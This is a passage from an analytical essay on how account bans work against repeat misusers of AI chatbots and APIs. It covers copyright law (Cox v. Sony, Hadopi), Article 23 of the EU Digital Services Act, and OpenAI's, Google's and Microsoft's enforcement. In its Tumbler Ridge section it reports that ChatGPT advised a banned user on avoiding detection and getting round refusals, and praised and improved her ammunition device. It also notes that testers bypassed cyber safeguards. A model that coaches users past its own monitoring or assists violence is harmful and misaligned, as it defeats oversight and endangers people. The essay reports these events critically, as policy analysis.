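The Twitter bans set users back because other people had to follow the new account, but a chatbot user has no followers to win back. Someone who drafts scam messages with a chatbot may lose saved conversations and the rest of a month's subscription, but the tool would be just as useful to them after five bans. This applies to one person with a second account, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, and even more to operators who run many accounts in parallel. People who publish what the model writes do have an audience, but it is on another service, so a chatbot ban doesn't remove it.

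A ban from a chatbot must therefore work mainly by keeping the person out. Ban evaders on Wikipedia were recognisable because they returned to the same pages, and a banned chatbot user who resumes the same project may be recognisable by its subject and wording. But the Wikipedia model needed three edits to identify an evader, and a chatbot user may obtain a harmful answer within three requests.

AI companies could also give users something to lose, for example by reserving higher usage limits or more capable models for accounts with a long clean record. The better behaviour of Zhihu's badge holders after a ban weakly supports this idea. Such rewards would do little to stop someone who needs only a basic account to cause harm.

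## The legal duty to cut off repeat offenders, and Cox v. Sony

Companies mostly decide for themselves when to ban a user, but American copyright law has long given them a financial reason to do it. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online service gets special protection from lawsuits over its users' piracy only if it has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox Communications, an internet provider, lost that protection because it hardly ever cut anyone off. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox was not liable even without the protection.

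### The repeat-infringer rule

The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, offers protections known as safe harbours to services that carry, temporarily store, host or link to material for users. To qualify, a service must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell its users about the policy.

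The rule sets no number of strikes, no expiry period and no intermediate penalties. As Sawicki pointed out in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, it also doesn't precisely define "repeat infringer", so it leaves open whether an unproven accusation counts. The statute gives a number only in a provision for universities. That provision shields them from responsibility for a lecturer's copying if, among other conditions, they have received no more than two infringement notices about that person in three years.

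Users also have more protection when they lose a file than when they lose an account. A host that removes a file after a complaint must notify the user and restore the file within 14 business days of a valid objection, unless the copyright owner goes to court. The statute has no such procedure for account terminations.

The US Copyright Office has since suggested milder penalties for some internet subscribers, such as slower connections. According to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Copyright Office*, the Office reasoned that losing internet access in a place with only one broadband provider does more harm than being banned from a social network that has ready substitutes.

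The rule is only a condition of the safe harbour, so a service may ignore it and give up that protection, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A copyright owner who sued would still have to prove that the service is liable under ordinary copyright law.

### Thirteen steps and 32 disconnections

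In 2013 and 2014, a contractor for Sony and other music companies monitored file-sharing networks and reported the internet addresses of apparent pirates to Cox. Cox responded with a 13-step process that began with polite requests and ended with termination. Cox received at least 163,148 notices in about two years and terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that Cox cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers over the same period for not paying their bills.

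That is about one termination for every 5,100 notices. The ratio may make Cox look more lenient than it was, because one account can receive many notices and others may have received only one. It also doesn't measure how many subscribers stopped infringing after a warning. But a subscriber who knew these numbers would have had little reason to fear termination.

In a separate case in 2018, a federal appeals court found that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and so could not use the safe harbour. The music companies sued the same year. A jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. In 2024 the appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld part of the verdict. It reasoned that Cox had traced repeat infringement to particular subscribers and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

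### The Supreme Court's reversal

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. In their view, a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the company encouraged infringement, as Grokster did when it marketed its file-sharing software to former Napster users, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had not promoted piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses. Cox was therefore not liable even if it knew that particular customers would probably infringe again.

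The Court also counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that the company had discouraged infringement, so they helped Cox's defence even though they were too weak to qualify it for the safe harbour.

Sony argued that the safe harbour would be pointless if providers were not liable for serving known infringers. The majority replied that the 1998 law only creates defences, and that failing to qualify for one doesn't make anyone liable.

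Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox had not intended to help infringers but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. She wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability whatever they know or do. Without that risk, they have little legal reason to maintain graduated sanctions.

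*Getting Online Copyright Right* disputes this, arguing that the safe harbour still matters and that a power company isn't liable either when a customer announces that he plans to pirate. Ochoa gives a more practical reason to expect some sanction ladders to survive. Companies that host files can still be liable on grounds that require no intent, so they still want the safe harbour. Sotomayor's objection is therefore much stronger for internet providers than for a site like YouTube.

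Ochoa also criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony, which won a similar case over its video recorders in 1984, had no further contact with buyers and couldn't know which of them would infringe. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could cut them off once it learned they were infringing.

### An internet address is not a person

Sotomayor cleared Cox because the company didn't know who the infringers were. A notice identified an internet address, which usually belongs to a household or business. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was likely to infringe there again, but not which family member, or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served universities, hospitals, military bases and smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own. Terminating one of their connections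 would cut off everyone who relied on it.

Counting strikes against a connection can make a household look like a repeat offender when no one in it has reoffended. If four students share a house and each downloads one album, the house may receive four notices. Disconnection also deters poorly when the person downloading is not the one who would have to find another provider.

A chatbot account usually identifies a user more closely than an internet address does, but families and colleagues share logins. A business may send requests from thousands of customers through one account, so a penalty on the whole organisation can punish people who did nothing wrong. Account linking carries a similar risk if it relies heavily on internet addresses, because two strangers in one dormitory could look like one operator.

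### What the ruling means for AI companies

Suppose a subscriber repeatedly uses a chatbot to reproduce song lyrics and publishes them. After *Cox*, a music company can't win a contributory infringement claim merely by showing that the AI company knew and left the account open. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue technology companies whose tools some people use to infringe. An AI company could still be liable if it advertised its model as a way to copy protected works.

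The ruling doesn't address direct infringement. Cox only carried data, but a language model produces the text itself, so a copyright owner could argue that the AI company made the copy and infringed directly. The Court also didn't decide when a company is vicariously liable, meaning that it profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. An AI company that charges by the amount of text processed might find that defence harder to use.

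It is also unclear whether the repeat-infringer rule gives AI companies any reason to ban users. The safe harbours cover carrying, temporarily storing, hosting and linking to material, and a newly generated answer doesn't clearly fall under any of these.

*Cox* concerns copyright, so it doesn't settle what a company must do when it learns that a user is planning a scam or an attack. Lawsuits over violence by a banned user raise different legal questions. Companies also remain free to ban people for their own reasons.

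### France's three-step law

France enacted a system of graduated sanctions for online piracy in 2009, which became known as Hadopi after the agency that ran it. The agency sent warnings after the first two detections, by email and then by registered letter. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the subscriber's internet connection for up to a month. French law avoids part of the attribution problem by requiring subscribers to make sure that nobody uses their connection for piracy, so the subscriber is at fault for failing to prevent the download, whoever did it.

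The agency rarely reached the last step. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reports 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than 1,000 third warnings, with only 54 cases leading to legal action by December 2013. Techdirt's *Does The 'Three Strikes' Approach Work, In Any Sense?* (2013) reports that France ordered one disconnection, then suspended it while moving away from that penalty.

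Only about a tenth as many people received a second warning as a first. The law required the agency to monitor at random and did not let it target people it had already warned, so many of the other nine in ten may have carried on without being caught again.

The best-known evidence in the law's favour is *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014), which compared weekly iTunes sales in France with sales in five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales were 22 to 25 percent higher than the comparison predicted. The estimated rise was 30 percent for rap and hip hop, which people pirated heavily, and 7 percent for genres such as classical and jazz, which they pirated less. This pattern fits a fall in piracy, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal rise in every genre.

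Sales began to rise in March 2009, during the parliamentary debate and about 18 months before the first warning. The agency had imposed no penalties by the end of the study, so the rise can't come from people learning from their own punishment. People may have feared a law they had heard about, which would be general deterrence, or the publicity may have made them think about paying for music.

Something unrelated could also have raised French sales that spring, and the newspaper *Le Monde* suggested the iPhone. Danaher, Smith and Telang replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in the comparison countries, but they accepted that other explanations were possible and that a purely educational law might have worked too. The record companies supplied the data, and their trade body paid Danaher to present the results, though the researchers say they worked independently.

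Arnold and colleagues think education is the more likely explanation. They argue that deterrence is weaker when the first warning carries no penalty, because people can pirate until the warning arrives and then stop. The chance of detection should then affect how much people pirate but not whether they start.

They tested this with a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. In a simple comparison, people who thought detection was ten percentage points more likely were one point less likely to use the file-sharing networks that the agency monitored. But people who already pirate may judge the risk differently, and after correcting for this, the researchers found no statistically significant effect. They conclude that the law did not substantially deter piracy.

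That conclusion is too strong. The corrected estimate was about five times larger than the simple one, but so imprecise that it was compatible with either a sizeable deterrent effect or none. Few respondents had received a warning, so the survey also can't show how warnings affected the people who got them. It does give some evidence of evasion. Among people with many pirates in their social circle, those who used unmonitored sources were less likely to use the monitored networks.

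In *Evaluating Graduated Response*, Giblin (2014) examined whether such schemes in several countries reduced infringement, enlarged the legal market or encouraged more creative work. She told TorrentFreak that she had found "little to no evidence" of the first two effects (*Anti-Piracy “Strike” Schemes Are Not Effective, Research Shows*). She objected that studies reporting less file-sharing ignored people who had switched to streaming sites and other sources.

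Her objection also applies to a more recent figure from Arcom, the French regulator that replaced the agency in 2022. Arcom (2025) credits the scheme with educating users, despite its cost, and cites an 80 percent fall in the use of file-sharing networks. It acknowledges that piracy remains widespread and keeps changing form.

In April 2026 France's highest administrative court ruled that the scheme breached European law and ordered the government to bring it into compliance. According to the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy*, the regulator could cross-reference people's data more than twice without a judge's approval, even though this may infringe their privacy. Under a three-step ladder, the regulator has to recognise the same subscriber at least three times, so the privacy limit seems to apply just where the serious penalties begin.

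### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has a broader rule. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable period and after a warning. American law calls for termination and does not mention a warning.

Before suspending anyone, the platform must examine the individual case. It has to consider at least four factors:

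- the number of manifestly illegal items in a given period
- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

Because of the second factor, a platform applying Article 23 cannot simply count strikes. Five illegal posts out of ten suggest a different kind of user from five out of 10,000. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms, with examples of what it considers when deciding how long a suspension lasts. It may set stricter penalties of its own, including bans.

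The same article, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025), also requires platforms to warn people who misuse notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a time. This is a useful protection for users wherever accusations can lead to penalties.

Article 23 covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store content at a user's request and spread it to the public. Small companies are generally exempt. The Act doesn't list which AI services qualify, but a public gallery of AI-generated images normally would, and so would a social network where people post them. A public directory of user-built chatbots probably would too. Private chatbot conversations and businesses' direct connections to a model don't spread anything to the public. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot in private for help with a scam therefore has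 no right under Article 23 to a warning before the company closes the account.

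## OpenAI's escalating penalties for API users

Article 23 doesn't require an AI company to warn a business before cutting off its API (application programming interface) access to a model, but the large providers have written warning systems for these customers anyway. An API lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and receive the answers. A language school, for example, can build a conversation tutor on an OpenAI model without training its own. The pupils have accounts with the school and may never deal with OpenAI, so if one of them misuses the tutor, OpenAI may know only which organisation sent the request.

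OpenAI can penalise the organisation, which may have done nothing wrong, or try to reach the individual through it. Its rules do both.

### A week to fix the problem

OpenAI introduced these penalties with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes GPT-5 as the first model OpenAI released through the API while treating it as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

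According to OpenAI's developer guide, automated classifiers sort requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high-risk threshold, its software receives an error and OpenAI sends a warning email. If the requests continue after a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. The guide still names GPT-5, but its code samples use the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, so the same steps presumably apply to later models.

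OpenAI doesn't say how many risky requests count as "repeatedly", so offenders can't stay just under the limit as they can with Xbox's published scale. But this also means honest developers can't tell how close a busy application is to losing access.

The organisation keeps its access during the week, and the misuser may too. OpenAI reduces this risk by also checking requests and answers as they happen and blocking those it judges dangerous. On deliberately hard test cases, the checks for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A request that the checks miss gets an answer and probably adds nothing to the organisation's record. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within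 hours. They could see how the safeguards classified each attempt, which a real attacker can't, but someone with such a method might never receive a warning.

### Delays and permanent blocks for single users

To penalise one end user, OpenAI needs the developer to tell users apart. The developer's application can do this by sending a safety identifier, a code for the end user, with each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make the code by hashing a username or email address, which means scrambling it so that the same input always gives the same result. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one user without learning who they are. The identifier replaced an older field called "user" that served the same purpose, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

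OpenAI's mildest step against an individual is to delay the answer while it runs further checks. It then either releases the answer or stops the request before any text appears. A legitimate user delayed by mistake waits only a few moments. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

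The next, far heavier penalty is to block the user's identifier. OpenAI does this when it has high confidence that the user violated its policies, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. Even a successful complaint would not reopen it, because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". An organisation that loses its account, by contrast, can appeal through a link in the closure email, according to OpenAI's help pages.

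In a 2025 test on difficult examples, about 35 percent of the biology conversations that OpenAI's monitor flagged as dangerous were not dangerous. The share of false alarms in ordinary use could be higher or lower, because ordinary requests are easier to classify but dangerous ones are much rarer. OpenAI presumably wants more evidence than one flag before it blocks anybody, and the GPT-5 report mentions both human and automated review. OpenAI's documents don't give an error rate for the blocks themselves.

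The end user may also never receive an explanation. OpenAI doesn't have their address, so it sends warnings and deactivation notices to the developer, who has to pass them on. A developer that shows only a generic error message would waste any effect the warning might have had, much as Facebook did when it hid comments without telling the people who wrote them.

OpenAI also has intermediate penalties, though not all of them are available everywhere. It may monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove access to its most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or invite the user to apply for approved access. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A user flagged by mistake then loses some answers but can still use the service.

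### Milder rules for cybersecurity

OpenAI treats suspected hacking more leniently than suspected work on biological weapons, at least at first. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation or user that exceeds a threshold of suspicious activity may temporarily lose access to the most capable models while OpenAI reviews the case.

| | General rules, now applied mainly to biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity rules |
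|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Error and warning email, then loss of access if the requests continue, usually after seven days | Temporary loss of access if the developer sends no safety identifiers |
| Individual user | Delayed answers, then a permanent block | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings |
| Way back | OpenAI can't unblock an identifier | Support may restore access before the seven days end |

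Under the general rules, an organisation has seven days to fix the problem before it loses access. Under the cybersecurity rules, the seven days appear to be the length of the penalty, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner.

The leniency makes sense because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A company trying to repair a flaw in its software has to find it first, and so does a thief trying to exploit it. OpenAI admits that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security work. But a temporary penalty also lets a real attacker regain access, and the Roblox experiments gave little sign that longer suspensions have a lasting effect.

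Under the cybersecurity rules, if a developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI penalises one user instead of the whole organisation and promises human review and warnings first. It makes no such promise to an organisation that sends no identifiers.

Some organisations have an agreement that OpenAI will not store their requests. For them, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

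### One misuser among 10,000 users

Suppose a company runs a study app with 10,000 users who each send ten requests a day. One user keeps asking how to produce a toxin. That user's requests are ten of the app's 100,000 daily requests, and the company doesn't know about them.

Suppose one of a study app's 10,000 users misuses the model, and the app sends no safety identifiers. OpenAI sees a risky pattern coming from the company as a whole, so it emails the company a warning and gives it about a week to find the source. The company may succeed if it keeps logs of who asked what. If it can't find the source, all 10,000 users lose access to the model through the app, including the 9,999 who weren't involved. The misuser can sign up for another study app.

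Under the cybersecurity rules, the company might not get the week before being suspended, because OpenAI could suspend it first and review the traffic afterwards. In a seven-day suspension, users would lose a total of 70,000 days of access, and the misuser would account for seven of those days.

If the app sends identifiers, OpenAI can delay the misuser's answers and then block only that person's identifier. The other 9,999 users notice nothing, and the app can keep running while the company looks into the case.

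A misuser can get a new code by signing up again with a new email address. If OpenAI blocks a code only after 15 suspicious requests, someone who opens ten accounts gets 150 attempts. Once those ten codes are blocked, the company could also appear to have ten misusers instead of one. OpenAI warns that repeated violations can still lead it to cut off the whole organisation, so other users could lose access if the company fails to keep one person out.

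There is a case for penalising the developer's whole organisation, since it controls who may register and may hold payment details and customer histories that OpenAI never sees. Without the threat of losing all its access, it would have as little reason as Cox had to turn away a paying user.

Developers object that they can't enforce a rule when they can't tell what breaks it. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer complains that requests can count against an organisation even though the model answered them normally, and would prefer the model to refuse them. This is a fair point about single requests, but some misuse becomes apparent only across many requests, and the model can't refuse the early ones on that basis.

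Some developers also say they received no warning. One in Kazakhstan wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI closed their organisation on 30 March 2026 without naming a violation and rejected an appeal in less than a day. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a British developer of consumer apps suspected that users' actions had led to the deactivation. Both reports give only the developer's side, and OpenAI reserves the right to act without a warning in serious cases. But if the British developer was right, the developer lost access because of what users did, which safety identifiers are supposed to prevent.

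### How a blocked user can return

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them, though they can become compulsory in practice after misuse. The GPT-5 report states that if OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it will recommend that the developer add identifiers, and may revoke access if the developer declines.

Developers who do use identifiers can easily leave gaps. OpenAI has separate APIs for tasks such as text, images and live speech, and identifiers don't carry over between them, so the developer has to send the same one to each. If the developer forgets to send it for the voice feature, someone whom OpenAI has blocked from the text feature could probably still use the voice feature.

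For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests a code that identifies the session instead of the person, so a visitor can escape a block by starting a new session. Each developer also makes its own codes, so a person blocked in one app will usually appear to be a new user in another, unless both apps hashed the same email address in the same way.

The largest gap is that blocked users can open new accounts, and OpenAI leaves it to developers to stop them. OpenAI says in its guide that the blocks are effective only if developers do this. It advises them to require a login and suggests linking it to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account. Asking for a credit card or an identity document reduces the risk further. These checks also put off legitimate customers. A student who wants help with one essay may not hand over a credit card, and a small company competing for such students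 has a good reason not to ask for one.

A developer could also deliberately give a blocked user a new code. If OpenAI blocked the user by mistake, this may be the only way to let them back in. But it would look the same to OpenAI as helping a real offender return, and OpenAI looks for developers who try to circumvent its safeguards.

OpenAI has more control over its direct customers. Where it asks for proof of identity, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if they try to verify more. A banned developer would therefore need somebody else's documents to verify a second organisation. OpenAI also mentions measures against a bad actor who uses several accounts, but does not explain them. Such measures have not always worked on its consumer service, where a banned ChatGPT user opened a second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

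Like other chatbot bans, blocking an identifier works mainly by keeping the person out, and how long that lasts depends mostly on how hard the app makes it to sign up again. The block might also deter people who had to show identification to join.

### Approved access for biologists and security workers

OpenAI concedes in the GPT-5.6 report that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool", because the same request can serve research or an attack. Its main remedy is approved access, which gives people and organisations that pass a check answers that the model would refuse to others. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

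Approved access gives users something to lose. A laboratory that has passed the checks can't simply return under a new name, so the threat of losing approval should deter it much more than a block deters an anonymous app user. But laboratories willing to go through the checks are probably among the least likely to misuse the model.

The biology scheme is only for organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, do research that fits their institutional mission, have channels for reporting misconduct, and name a person to watch for misuse by insiders. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, so approved users get less due process than the Oversight Board wants for Instagram users.

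An earlier version of the scheme was open only to select institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, is separate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with business agreements can request it, and laboratories at American universities have their own plan.

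OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security workers more options, at two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive tasks such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and, OpenAI says, is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Buying a subscription doesn't guarantee approval. Organisations may use either level only for internal work, so a developer can't pass the looser rules on to its app's users.

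Individuals applying for Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is logging in). These requirements make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account or for a suspended user to borrow one.

Many of the complaints come from people who do legitimate work but don't belong to the right sort of organisation. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan wrote that their university has no institutional account and that they pay for their own. OpenAI's checks had blocked their question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during a virus infection. In the same discussion, an American doctoral student in immunology proposed that OpenAI verify individuals once a year using background checks, transcripts and published papers.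 Another scientist feared that the rules would further disadvantage researchers in Brazil and other countries with fewer resources. A user in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* reported similar blocks on ordinary tasks such as debugging code.

One researcher who applied through the individual route for security workers reported in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that the identity check succeeded but OpenAI still refused the application, and that support staff had no way to escalate it. OpenAI likewise states on its help page that support can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. It also apologises there for a technical error in verification that led it to remove access from some approved individuals, who had to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back.

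Like the public comments to the Oversight Board, these posts can't show how common the problem is. But several posters were considering a competitor's model or had already decided to switch. Individuals with honest purposes seem to have a real grievance, and the student's proposal would address much of it. OpenAI already checks individual identities for cybersecurity. Biology may call for more caution, because a mistake could do irreversible harm, but that is a reason to check individual biologists more thoroughly rather than not at all.

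### Google's and Microsoft's published rules

Google's escalating penalties for misuse of its Gemini models are more like those of the social platforms. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company may first email a developer to understand the use and help bring it within the rules. It may then limit usage, suspend access temporarily and, as a last resort, close it permanently. Closure can extend to other Google services, so it can be a much greater loss than a ban from a chatbot. Google provides an appeal link with a suspension or closure. It keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to detect violations.

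Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* likewise warns people who use its AI products directly that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on their whole Google account.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, pays more attention to intent. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, as when someone keeps trying to get around the safeguards. These factors resemble those Article 23 requires platforms to weigh. Once Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Customers who don't resolve the problem, or whose abuse is severe or recurring, may face suspension or termination. Google Cloud has a similar rule for its business customers.

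A temporary block can also come before any conversation with the customer. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer in May that abuse detection had blocked their Azure resource because of unusual behaviour. Varshney said frequent or repeated requests can trigger such a block, so a burst of legitimate work might set one off.

Microsoft, like OpenAI, has difficulty identifying the individual user responsible for abuse. It offers customers a report on potentially abusive users, but can compile it only from the user information customers send with their requests. Microsoft lets some customers with sensitive data opt out of human review. If automated checks suggest severe or recurring abuse, it may ask these customers to turn human review back on to reduce their risk of losing access.

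Of the three companies, only OpenAI attaches a number of days to its penalties. None states how many violations lead to each step, so their API customers know less than Xbox players do about how close they are to the next penalty.

None of these documents from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft includes figures on how many organisations stop sending risky requests after a warning, or how many blocked users come back. A reoffence rate for end users would be hard to calculate, because a returning user with a new identifier looks like a new person. A rate for organisations would be much easier. OpenAI could report how many of the organisations it warned had stopped within the seven days, and compare them with organisations that had come just short of a warning, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments on Facebook. Even that comparison wouldn't show whether the developer had removed the misuser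 or the misuser had moved to another app.

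## The Tumbler Ridge case, a banned ChatGPT user with a second account

OpenAI deals with ChatGPT users directly, so it can penalise one without a developer's help. In June 2025 it closed the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, but decided not to tell the police. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account, and eight months after the ban she killed eight people.

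### From the ban to the attack

OpenAI's automated system flagged the first account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president for global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O’Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. The magazine Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated telling the police and that company leaders decided against it.

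The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI discovered her second account once her name was public, and told the police about that too.

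O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account. The best evidence on its use comes from Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of her chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings that she used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and that her last exchanges took place on the day of the attack. News reports say she created the second account after the ban, in which case she had it for at most about eight months.

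The lawsuits against OpenAI make further claims, which no court has yet tested. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) and Michigan Public (2026) report the main claims about the company's conduct.

| Claim in the lawsuits | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities | The case did not meet the threshold for a referral |
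| The global affairs team, which is responsible for public relations, overruled the safety team | The head of that team had no part in the decision, and public relations played no role |
| OpenAI failed to act when the user created a second account | It did not know about that account until after the attack |

The claim that some safety staff wanted to alert the police appears in Wall Street Journal reporting as well as in the lawsuits. It is much less clear who made the final decision and why.

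### A threshold that required imminence

Before the attack, OpenAI's published policy was that it might tell the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. But a threat can be credible long before it is imminent, because someone may describe the attack they want to carry out months before they choose a date or get a gun.

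Once OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer see there whether the danger was growing. Waiting for clearer signs before making a referral might be reasonable if the company could keep watching, but after a ban, someone it caught early might never meet the threshold unless it recognised them on a new account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. The criteria now take into account that a user may be close to violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria if it discovered that account today.

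This is a significant admission, but OpenAI made it knowing what the user had gone on to do. In June, the case may have looked much like many others. O'Leary also wrote that the work with outside experts had begun "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably started before the attack. OpenAI could then have applied the new criteria to people it had already banned. She did not mention any such review, which should take little work if staff debate calling the police in only a few cases.

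### What the ban achieved

The ban targeted the right person, but at most it kept her off ChatGPT until she began using the second account. There is no sign that it deterred her, and losing a chatbot account is unlikely to matter much to someone contemplating murder and suicide.

She also learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her conversations. According to Vennavally-Rao, ChatGPT then explained why the company had flagged them and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. ChatGPT still refused some requests, but she reportedly used the same advice to get round the refusals. OpenAI can keep explaining bans to users, as due process requires, while training its models not to help anyone avoid detection.

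A new account has no history, so a reviewer reading the second account's conversations would not have known that colleagues had once debated calling the police about the same person. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, a reviewer may have treated her as a first offender, and if not, the monitoring missed discussions of firearms and explosives and long fantasies about mass killing.

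### Should OpenAI have left the account open?

If OpenAI had left the first account open and watched it, the company would have gone on serving someone it considered dangerous, and the second account suggests how harmful that could be. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a later Mother Jones report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer and advised her on improving it.

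In a statement in another lawsuit, the pseudonymous plaintiff Doe (2026) describes a similar risk. Doe says that a man who regained his ChatGPT account kept using it to write false psychological profiles of Doe, which he sent to friends, family and colleagues. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November 2025 and says he still had access afterwards. These are one side's claims, but they illustrate how leaving a user's account open can harm others.

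Watching an account also helps only if somebody acts on what they see. OpenAI already had enough evidence in June 2025 for a referral under its current criteria. More conversations might have made the danger clearer, but the company would still have had to decide to contact the police.

A compromise would be to leave the account open, block every request related to violence and have staff read the rest. The user would get less help and would have less reason to open another account than after a ban. However, a private company would be secretly watching a suspect for months and, knowing the risk, would answer each harmful request that slipped past its filters. For someone reviewers think is capable of killing, a ban and a referral to the police seem better than a ban or monitoring alone. The ban removes one source of help, and the police can investigate the person whether or not they open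 another account.

### Recognising a banned user

OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who returned after a ban for violence. O'Leary did not explain why it missed Van Rootselaar. She promised that OpenAI would strengthen the system, give priority to finding the most dangerous offenders, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems detect possible violence. OpenAI has since said it has improved its detection of repeat violators. To show this, it could publish how many people it bans for violence, how many of them it later finds on another account, and how long that takes.

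OpenAI apparently needed only her name to find the second account, so something in the account must have pointed to her, perhaps an email address or the conversations themselves. If OpenAI had the same information from the first account, it might have found the second one before the attack by searching again every few weeks.

Automatic account linking has to rely on strong evidence to avoid penalising innocent people, but staff searching by hand for a few exceptionally worrying users could work with weaker evidence, provided that a match led to a closer look instead of an immediate ban. They would still miss someone who used a different name, device and email address, or who moved to another company's chatbot.

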